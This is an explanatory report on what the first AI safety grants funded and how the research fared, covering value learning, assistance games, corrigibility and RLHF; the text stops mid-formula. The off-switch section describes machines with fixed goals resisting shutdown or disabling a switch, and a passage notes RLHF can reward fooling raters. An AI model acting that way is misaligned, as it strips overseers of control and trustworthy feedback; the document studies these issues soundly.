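# What the first AI safety grants funded, and which research bets paid off

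## The first grant rounds and how they chose projects

AI safety is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people want and keeping their failures from turning into disasters. The field had very little money before 2015. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), the field's two main institutes each ran on about $1 million a year. One was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that did mathematical research on hypothetical, very capable machines. The other was the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A couple of other groups had just started.

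In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit, ran the first open competition for AI safety grants and awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. It held a second, smaller competition in 2018. Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, added money to the first round and later made its own grants, some far larger than FLI could afford. Most recipients had no clear picture of the technology they hoped to make safe. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, point out that Open Philanthropy entered the field two years before the transformer, the design that underlies modern language models, and seven years before ChatGPT. Enough time has now passed to see how the grants turned out.

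### The conference, the letter and the call

The competition grew out of a closed meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was young but already well connected. The programme in its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included three founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of FLI, paid for the meeting. FLI kept the press out and promised to share nobody's remarks without permission. The sessions covered the economics of automation, when human-level AI might arrive, law and ethics, and the "intelligence explosion", the conjecture that a machine able to improve its own design would soon surpass human intelligence. Bostrom and Elon Musk,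 who ran SpaceX and Tesla, spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), the meeting led to an open letter, a document of research priorities, and funding from Musk. The letter argued that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was timely and that there were concrete problems to start on. More than 8,600 people signed it, including research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. On 15 January, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a worldwide research programme, mostly for technical work. Musk said he was donating because the letter's signatories included leading researchers who said that safety mattered, and he agreed with them.

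The Future of Life Institute's request for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), grouped computer science topics under four headings. *Verification* meant proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?"). *Validity* concerned whether a system that satisfies its specification could still have unwanted consequences ("Did I build the right system?"). *Security* covered deliberate manipulation by outsiders. *Control* concerned how people could keep meaningful authority over a system once it was operating.

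In its call, FLI also sought work outside computer science. In law and ethics, it wanted research on who should be liable when an autonomous system does harm, whether states should ban some autonomous weapons, and how a driverless car should weigh a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. In economics, it wanted forecasts of the labour market and ideas on how a society with little employment could flourish. The education projects would be summer schools for graduate students and short courses for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. FLI also wanted to found a research centre that would compare possible AI policies, from company guidelines to global regulation, on questions such as whether anyone could verify compliance and whether the policy would stifle useful technology. FLI expected roughly 50% of the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy,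 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education.

The call described its list of topics as very incomplete. The list did not mention machines that learn what people want, although several of the winning projects were about that.

FLI told reviewers to score proposals by expected good per dollar. A risky project could win funding if the potential payoff was large enough, and reviewers could count a grant's benefit to a researcher's career. FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time, either because the work addressed advanced systems directly or because it solved a near-term problem on the way to them. FLI also wanted to "complement, not supplement, conventional funding", so a project that would suit the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was generally a poor fit. If the reviewers applied that rule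 well, most of the money would go to work that would not have happened otherwise.

### From 300 applications to 37 grants

Applicants had until 1 March 2015 to send a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a draft budget and a CV. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, reported at the end of March in *AI grant results* (2015) that about 300 had applied, asking for roughly $100 million in total. Expert reviewers chose the strongest quarter, and those applicants wrote full proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre, by 17 May. A panel ranked the proposals in late June. On 1 July FLI named the winners in an announcement that Kumar (2015) later republished in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. About one in eight applicants got a grant, or about half of those who reached the second stage.

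Musk had capped his contribution to this round at $6 million and required FLI to spend it at $2 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the yearly limit was a problem. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and usually wanted the same sum each year. A one-year project therefore used part of the first year's $2 million and none of the later years' money, so a panel that chose any short projects could not spend its whole budget. Open Philanthropy's staff had been reading the first-round applications with the help of a technical adviser, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that good proposals would go unfunded and added $1,186,000, enough for the round to fund every proposal the panel had judged strongest. They also looked for short projects that could be spread over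 more years, and many applicants agreed to this.

Open Philanthropy thought it was too early to be confident about which research directions would prove important, and hoped the round would attract people from many backgrounds with different approaches. It named a few favourites "with low confidence": making AI reasoning transparent, handling unfamiliar situations, getting systems to estimate their own uncertainty, and forecasting. It also thought early attempts at value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want instead of following a fixed goal, were worthwhile.

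Sources differ on what the round cost. FLI announced "about $7 million" in July 2015, and its annual report for that year gives $7.1 million, close to the combined $7.19 million from Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's addition. The individual awards in the same report add up to $6,704,830. FLI's archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, now gives $6.5 million. This figure is probably the lowest because some projects never received their full award, as FLI paid in instalments and made later ones depend on progress.

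FLI sorted its awards only by type: 32 research projects, one centre, and four grants for conferences and education. The table below groups them by idea, using the project descriptions in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* and the grant amounts in the annual report. Some placements are debatable. For example, Ramana Kumar's project applied formal verification tools to a problem about self-improving machines, so it could go in either of two rows.

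| Research line | Grants | Total | Lead researchers (award in thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning human values from behaviour and examples | 4 | $689,689 | Stuart Russell (343), Owain Evans (227), Long Ouyang (100), Kaj Sotala (20) |
| Oversight based on human judgments | 1 | $50,000 | Paul Christiano (50) |
| Formal verification: machine-checked proofs that a system meets its specification | 2 | $300,813 | André Platzer (200), Alex Aiken (101) |
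| Machine learning that fails safely | 6 | $1,059,581 | Percy Liang (255), Stefano Ermon (250), Thomas Dietterich (200), Brian Ziebart (134), Fuxin Li (122), Benjamin Rubinstein (99) |
| Agent foundations and self-improving agents | 4 | $581,800 | Benja Fallenstein (250), Bas Steunebrink (197), Seth Herd (98), Ramana Kumar (37) |
| Built-in ethics and explanations | 5 | $925,000 | Francesca Rossi (275), Vincent Conitzer (200), Manuela Veloso (200), Daniel Weld (200), Adrian Weller (50) |
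| Forecasting and setting priorities | 4 | $293,930 | Owen Cotton-Barratt (120), Seth Baum (100), Katja Grace (49), Bart Selman (25) |
| Policy, law and the economy | 7 | $2,355,210 | Nick Bostrom (1,500), David Parkes (200), Michael Wellman (200), Heather Roff (137), Michael Wooldridge (125), Peter Asaro (117), Michael Webb (76) |
| Workshops and education | 4 | $448,807 | Wendell Wallach (180), Anna Salamon (112), Jacob Steinhardt (88), Moshe Vardi (69) |

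Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should believe, decide and modify itself. MIRI, where Fallenstein worked, was the main center for it. Steunebrink's project, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, is in the same row of the table, although he thought proofs about self-improving machines rested on unrealistic assumptions. He proposed testing such machines against experience as they grew.

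The largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for the policy centre, which the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes as a joint venture of his institute and the Cambridge centre. This was 22% of the money, close to the planned share for policy. The six technical lines received 54%, also near the plan, and law, ethics, economics and forecasting together received about 17%. Only education fell well short of its planned share, receiving 7%, including workshops, instead of the 15% the call had expected.

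Most of the other awards were small by the standards of academic science. The 32 research projects averaged about $149,000 each, usually over two or three years, and ten received less than the call's approximate minimum of $100,000. Finalists had heard that cheaper proposals stood a better chance. The smallest grant, $20,000, paid for Sotala's work on teaching machines human concepts. Christiano got $50,000 to study a system that does what a human overseer would want, without asking each time.

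Thirteen of the 37 lead researchers appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico, and their grants make up about half of the money, which might raise doubts about how open the competition was. The grant to Bostrom's centre accounts for much of that share. Without it, the conference guests hold 12 of 36 grants and 35% of the funds, so their awards were not unusually large. The field had only two small institutes and a handful of interested professors, so any procedure would have produced a good deal of overlap.

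### A narrower round in 2018

The July 2015 announcement set aside the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whatever areas turned out most promising. When FLI opened its second competition in December 2017, it accepted only projects that dealt directly with artificial general intelligence (AGI) or could explain why they were a necessary step towards making it safe. AGI meant AI that can outperform people at all cognitive tasks. FLI's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) argued that many institutions and funders had entered AI safety since the first round, but that most worked on near-term problems and few resources went to AGI. FLI expected to spend about 70% on technical subjects and 30% on everything else, and it warned applicants against recasting an existing research programme to fit the theme.

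Competition was stiffer. Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* gives 181 applicant teams and requests for $47 million, against awards of $2 million. Ten teams won, or about one in eighteen. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, listed them:

- Allan Dafoe, Yale, $276,000, for a programme on the governance of AI.
- Marcus Hutter, Australian National University, $276,000, for a formal study of how to control an idealised, universally capable AI.
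- Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford, $250,000, for safe learning and verification in systems where people and AI work together.
- Owain Evans, Oxford, $225,000, for "factored cognition", which breaks a hard question into pieces small enough to answer one at a time.
- The Anh Han, Teesside, $224,747, for models of how to make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements.
- José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge, $220,000, for a study of different kinds of general intelligence and their risks.
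- Peter Stone, Texas, $200,000, for robots that cooperate with unfamiliar partners and take moral feedback.
- Josh Tenenbaum, MIT, $150,000, for reverse-engineering fair cooperation.
- Stefano Ermon, Stanford, $100,000, for inferring the values of several agents at once from their behaviour.
- James Miller, Smith College, $78,289, for a guide to utility functions, the mathematical description of an agent's goals.

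Only Evans and Ermon had also led projects in 2015, and both had changed subject. Evans had moved from inferring values to dividing up reasoning, and Ermon had moved from reliable probability calculations to inferring values. None of the ten titles is about detecting when a learning system is going wrong, although safe failure in machine learning had been the best-funded technical line of the first round. The most likely reason is the rule about AGI, since by then detecting failures looked like ordinary machine learning research that could be funded in the usual ways. The first round had supported more than 40 papers, according to Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI.

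### Open Philanthropy's own grants

The balance of money had shifted by then. Open Philanthropy estimated in 2016 that AI had at least a 10% chance of transforming the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did within 20 years. It was unsure which measures would help, so, as Berger and Oehlsen describe, it paid for academic research, new institutions and the training of people, and it deliberately backed grantees who disagreed with one another. Among its main direct grants from 2016 to 2019 were:

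- Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's new centre at Berkeley: $5.6 million in 2016.
- MIRI: $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017.
- FLI: $100,000 towards its plans for 2016, and another $100,000, mainly to run a call for technical research.
- OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory: $30 million over three years, from 2017.
- Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, for technical safety research: $2.4 million in 2017.
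- Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford: $1.3 million in 2017.
- Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University: $55 million in 2019.

Russell's case shows the difference in scale. When Open Philanthropy considered funding his centre, he already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. He thought the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. FLI's grant to him, its largest for any single research project, would have covered a few weeks at that rate.

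### Verdicts and credit

This report gives each research line one of four verdicts, based on its status in December 2026. A line is *in use* if its methods or institutions are part of how people build, test or govern AI today. It is *absorbed* if the work continues inside a wider academic field and nobody pursues it as a separate safety effort any more. It is *revived* if it went quiet for years and later drew new money or results. It has *ended* if its own proponents stopped working on it, or if it left no active successors. Revived lines have their own category because anyone judging them during the quiet years would have counted them as failures.

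These verdicts concern ideas, and an idea can succeed without help from whoever funded an early version of it. A grant therefore gets credit for a result only where the paper's acknowledgements or the funder's own records connect the two. Russell's laboratory had several funders, so a paper's subject is weak evidence of which one paid for it. *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) record of his 2015 award, proposes "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", a technique for working out someone's goals from what they do. The grant would get credit for a later paper that developed such an extension if the paper thanked FLI, but not if it thanked only DARPA.

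The rule misses some funded work and overcredits some grants, because researchers sometimes forget to thank funders and sometimes thank those who paid for little more than travel. Even an accurate acknowledgement shows only that the money reached the work. It doesn't show the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. FLI had designed its call to avoid projects that others would support, but in 2015 Open Philanthropy still thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found the money elsewhere.

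## Learning human values by watching people

Four of the 2015 grants funded projects on how a machine could learn from people's behaviour and examples what they want. The largest went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley, who had helped to invent inverse reinforcement learning, the technique his project built on. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes someone's behaviour, assumes that the behaviour earns close to the highest possible reward, and looks for a reward function that would make this true.

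The technique interested safety researchers because designers often write bad reward functions. In an example from Russell's textbook, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, indefinitely. A robot that learned its goal by watching people might avoid such mistakes, but people's behaviour is an imperfect guide to their wishes. The Future of Life Institute pointed out in its summary of Russell's project that humanity's failure to cure cancer is no evidence that people don't care about it.

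### A game with one shared reward

In June 2016, Russell's group published the project's main product, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper identified two flaws in the plan of having a robot watch people and copy their rewards. The first is that a robot that copied its owner's morning preferences would want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of satisfying the human and having it use what it observes to get better at that. The harder problem is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people behave as if nobody were watching. A person who makes coffee as efficiently as possible would teach the robot less than one who explains the steps, shows it where the spare coffee is and lets it try.

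They therefore described the situation as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human and the robot act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a number or set of numbers, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. Teaching and learning don't have to be programmed in, because both players get more reward when the robot finds out what θ is.

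An office-supplies example shows why a good demonstrator should sometimes act suboptimally. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human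 who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to violate the assumption behind inverse reinforcement learning.

They tested the idea in a simulated navigation task. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. One type of demonstrator, the expert, collected as much reward as possible, while the other, the teacher, gave up some reward to follow a more informative path. In one example, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the teacher visited both good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had watched the teacher lost significantly less reward in the second half.

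The robot also learned best when it assumed that the demonstrator made some mistakes. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration, and one that expected perfection couldn't distinguish between the many reward functions that predicted the same path. The experiment had no human participants. It shows that teaching works when the teacher knows how the robot learns, which is a lot to expect of a user.

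A mathematical result in the paper also shaped the later work. Games in which two players hold private information are extremely hard to solve in general. Here only θ is private, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state of the world, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The robot needs to keep only its current probabilities for θ, not the history behind them. This made the game exponentially easier, but POMDPs are still hard, and for years researchers could solve only tiny ones.

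### When a robot should let people switch it off

The same four researchers then used the framework to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The researchers asked whether making the machine uncertain about its goal would change this.

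In the off-switch game, the robot has an action in mind but doesn't know how much the human would value it. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses the off switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
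|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Waiting for a perfect human is worth three times as much as acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. With an imperfect human, acting is better once the human's error rate e rises above 0.4. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p above one half, waiting is better than acting as long as e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 95% confident therefore gains from waiting only if the human errs less than 5% of the time, and a robot that is certain gains nothing from waiting even for a perfect human.

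Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, whatever probabilities the robot assigns, waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. In that case, the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. A weaker incentive is sometimes appropriate. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

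A designer who makes a robot extremely uncertain to try to guarantee its obedience also makes it less useful, because a robot that doubts everything can't tell which action to propose. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

The model has an important gap, which they acknowledged. The robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it had another way to learn this, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Their treatment of human error was also narrow. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human mistakes, on the grounds that the original assumptions were typically unrealistic.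 The game shows clearly why uncertainty can make a machine accept correction, a property called corrigibility, but the protection depends on how accurately the machine estimates its own reliability and ours.

### People who procrastinate

Owain Evans, then at Oxford, used his grant to study people who act against their own wishes, such as someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. Most inverse reinforcement learning programs treat mistakes as random noise. Daily smoking doesn't look random, so such a program would infer that the smoker likes smoking.

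In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman built people's mistakes into the model. They used hyperbolic discounting, a standard account of impatience in which the value of a reward d days away is multiplied by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures the person's impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow feels like $55, so the person takes $100 today. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days feels like $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then prefers the $100 when day 30 arrives.

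Some people foresee that they will give in to temptation, and others don't. In the paper's main example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes the shortest route to the café, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. Beth is sophisticated and takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. Given a person's path, the program calculates the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and self-knowledge. It can also allow for ignorance. Someone who walks up to a closed noodle shop and then eats elsewhere may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

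Evans and colleagues compared the program's conclusions with those of human judges. In one experiment, 120 people rated explanations for the two routes, and rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without any information about the walker's tastes or knowledge. Their three most likely kinds of explanation matched the program's, but both lists ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. The program calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought the person did.

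That last result is weaker than it looks. The margin of error on the 54% was 7 points, so an even split was possible, and the share of people who pick an answer is a different quantity from a program's confidence in it. The experiments do show that people explain odd choices by temptation and ignorance, and that a program can reproduce this in a very simple setting, a grid with a few restaurants. They fell far short of the work promised in the proposal, which was to run tests on real-world data and investigate whether a machine could learn all human values this way.

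The paper lists the FLI grant as support for all three researchers. Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote a free online textbook, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. It teaches readers to build such agents and run them in a browser.

Long Ouyang's smaller project in the same group of grants proposed to model how a user picks examples to convey an intention, the same relationship between teacher and learner that Russell's group had put into its game. The project concerned programs that write code from examples, which may satisfy a request too literally. Asked for a word that starts with "a", such a program may return "a".

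### Can behaviour reveal values at all?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), two researchers with ties to Evans's Oxford institute, soon found a limit to the whole approach. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they divided a person into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. They showed that even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine what the person wants, because any reward function can produce the same behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

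Scientists usually deal with an excess of possible explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
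- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite of everything they do.

The simplest explanations of a person's behaviour need little more than a description of it. A sensible explanation needs far more detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what they will pay for wine less. Worse, reversing both the values and the planner, which turns values into actions, gives an explanation that fits equally well and is almost the same length. For example, Alice might eat a doughnut because she likes doughnuts, or because she hates them and reliably does what she hates.

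Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the absurd explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language. They conjectured that the sensible one is much longer, citing evidence from psychology and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple theory of human rationality. The conjecture is plausible, and the reversal of values is a serious problem even without it.

They did not despair over the result. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. A machine would need some of these "normative assumptions" too, and perhaps a few would be enough for it to learn the rest from data. Evans's program already had some, because its authors had decided in advance which biases to look for.

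*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) offered a partial reply for yes-or-no decisions made with incomplete information. A doctor deciding whether to treat a possible illness, for example, reveals how she weighs treating a healthy patient against missing a sick one. The paper gave conditions under which an observer can identify this trade-off exactly, even if the decision-maker is not optimal, and showed that this is easier when the decisions are more uncertain. The result is consistent with the theorem because it still relies on an assumption about how decisions relate to preferences, though the assumption is modest and the setting is narrow.

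Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the theorem either. An answer is also behaviour, and a machine has to assume something about how honest and well informed the answer is. The theorem implies that a machine can't learn values from observation without a theory of human error. Researchers can still argue about which theory to build in, and a wrong one could do a lot of damage.

### A centre at Berkeley

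In August 2016, Open Philanthropy made a five-year grant to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both 2016 game papers, joined Russell as investigators or collaborators. So did Bart Selman and Michael Wellman, who had won their own FLI grants. The planned topics included learning values from text and video, human inconsistency, and trade-offs between different people's wishes.

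Open Philanthropy hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a recognised part of computer science and help researchers enter it. It estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. It continued to support the centre. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* lists another $200,000 for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a five-year renewal of $11,955,246. Including the launch grant, the total is $17.7 million.

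FLI still has a good claim to some credit for the early work. Both game papers list it as a funder, and the first appeared two months before Open Philanthropy's launch grant. But the papers also list several other funders, and Russell had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since 1998. He would probably have pursued the idea without FLI, perhaps more slowly. The case that Open Philanthropy made a difference to the centre is stronger. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide that money soon.

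### From toy games to language models

The main technical problem after 2016 was solving the games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) sped up the calculation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Its method also did not require the human to be perfectly rational. Even so, studies over the following years mostly used small grids with at most about ten possible goals.

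Meanwhile, AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) wrote that assistance games had fallen behind because planning under uncertainty about the goal seemed computationally intractable and because assistance games need an accurate model of how people respond to the assistant. RLHF avoids both difficulties, but it can reward a system for fooling its raters and gives it little reason to ask what a user meant.

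Laidlaw and colleagues, who included Russell and Dragan, built a much larger game in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. An assistant helps a human build a house but can't see the human's plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. A standard learning algorithm mostly placed wrong blocks early in training, so it learned to do almost nothing. In the team's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the human's next moves, and a search algorithm adapted from the Go program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose actions.

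To model the human, they recorded five people over 18 building sessions and combined imitation of these recordings with planning. With this simulated partner, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. They then tested the assistant with real people, who built the same house alone and with different assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a system trained to imitate expert assistants. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed others like them.

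This is good evidence that the games can work beyond toy problems. It doesn't show that they beat RLHF, which Laidlaw and colleagues left out of the comparison because raters would struggle to judge a single step to the left or a single block. They proposed extending the method to chatbots by treating each message as a move in the game. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Russell's group has been working to scale up the games and apply them to language models.

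In August 2025, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* observed that nobody had yet applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, and proposed a version in which goals are ordinary sentences that can change during a conversation. By September 2026, researchers in Singapore and Oxford had a working system, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). A language model lists several guesses about what the user wants and simulates the answers to possible questions. The assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. This calculation is close to the one in the off-switch game, but it also takes the human's time into account.

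On a household planning task, their assistant satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted without asking first. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. Another language model simulated the users, so the result still needs a test with people.

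Recent theory has also shown that a robot needs more than uncertainty to be correctable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot that helps a human build one of two shapes from blocks. The human's shape requires the next block to go on the side. For the other shape, the side and the top are equally good. A robot using plain inverse reinforcement learning calculates that the human is only twice as likely to put a block on the side under their true goal as under the other one. If the robot starts with a 25% probability for the true goal, seeing the block on the side raises that to 40%, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, the human can't do anything to stop it.

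The remedy, as in 2016, is a robot that expects people to teach it. A human who wanted the other shape and was thinking about the robot would put the block on top, to avoid misleading it. So the robot takes a block on the side as a clear signal that the human doesn't want that other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this approach solves a special class of games exactly in one round, but solving assistance games in general remains intractable.

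Some researchers would rather not infer goals at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant trained to complete the obvious parts of a program and leave the user with more choices about what to do next. The paper also treats learning from human preferences, as in RLHF, as a special case of the assistance game where the human acts only to provide information about the reward. In that broad sense, AI companies use a method related to Russell's idea. But no leading company has announced that it trains its products by solving assistance games, and the shared mathematics doesn't show that RLHF came from this research.

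The verdict for this line of research is *revived*. Researchers at Berkeley never abandoned it, but for most of a decade they had an influential theory and only toy demonstrations, and a review in 2022 could fairly have called it a dead end for practical AI. Since 2025 they have produced an assistant that real people found useful and a method that works with language models. The verdict will change to *in use* if a company sells an assistant that uses such a method.

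## Training AI on human judgments

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, received a small grant in 2015 for a different approach from the value-learning projects. He wanted a machine that would only have to predict what a person would say about a particular decision. Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) presents this as a middle course between having an operator approve every decision, which becomes slow and expensive as AI improves, and letting a system pursue a goal without any oversight, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. In 2017, Christiano helped develop RLHF, the method of training on people's judgments that AI companies later adopted.

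### Predicting the overseer

Christiano explained the mechanism in the essay *Human in the counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps once in 100,000 tries. If it comes up heads, a person reviews the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and treats that prediction as the person's feedback.

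Suppose a program buys any asset that it expects to be worth more tomorrow. This rule fails if the asset is frozen or the purchase is illegal, and no designer can list every such exception. A program that is good at predicting people could predict that its overseer would object. Because the overseer reviews decisions only rarely, they can spend a long time on each one.

The coin matters because the system can't tell in advance which decisions someone will check. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano pointed out that the checked decisions are then a random sample of all decisions, so a system that behaves well on them must behave well in general. He admitted that this was close to ordinary machine learning in which people label a small part of the data. He had expected that training with human feedback could not define correct behaviour for very capable systems, but this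 idea changed his mind.

According to the grant proposal, the system might do harm by predicting the overseer wrongly, and the overseer might have to judge matters too complex for an unaided person to understand. The essay also includes the caveat that any form of oversight depends on the system cooperating.

### Learning from comparisons

Christiano was still at Berkeley when he, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five practical research problems. One of them, scalable oversight, was how to train a system when a proper evaluation of its work is too expensive to carry out often. He then moved to OpenAI, and in June 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, offered a practical answer. Three processes run at the same time:

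1. An agent acts in a game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. A neural network called a reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the comparisons so far. These scores are the predicted reward in step 1.

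The reward model converts scores into predictions about people with a formula from 1952. If clip A has a total score of rA and clip B has rB, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

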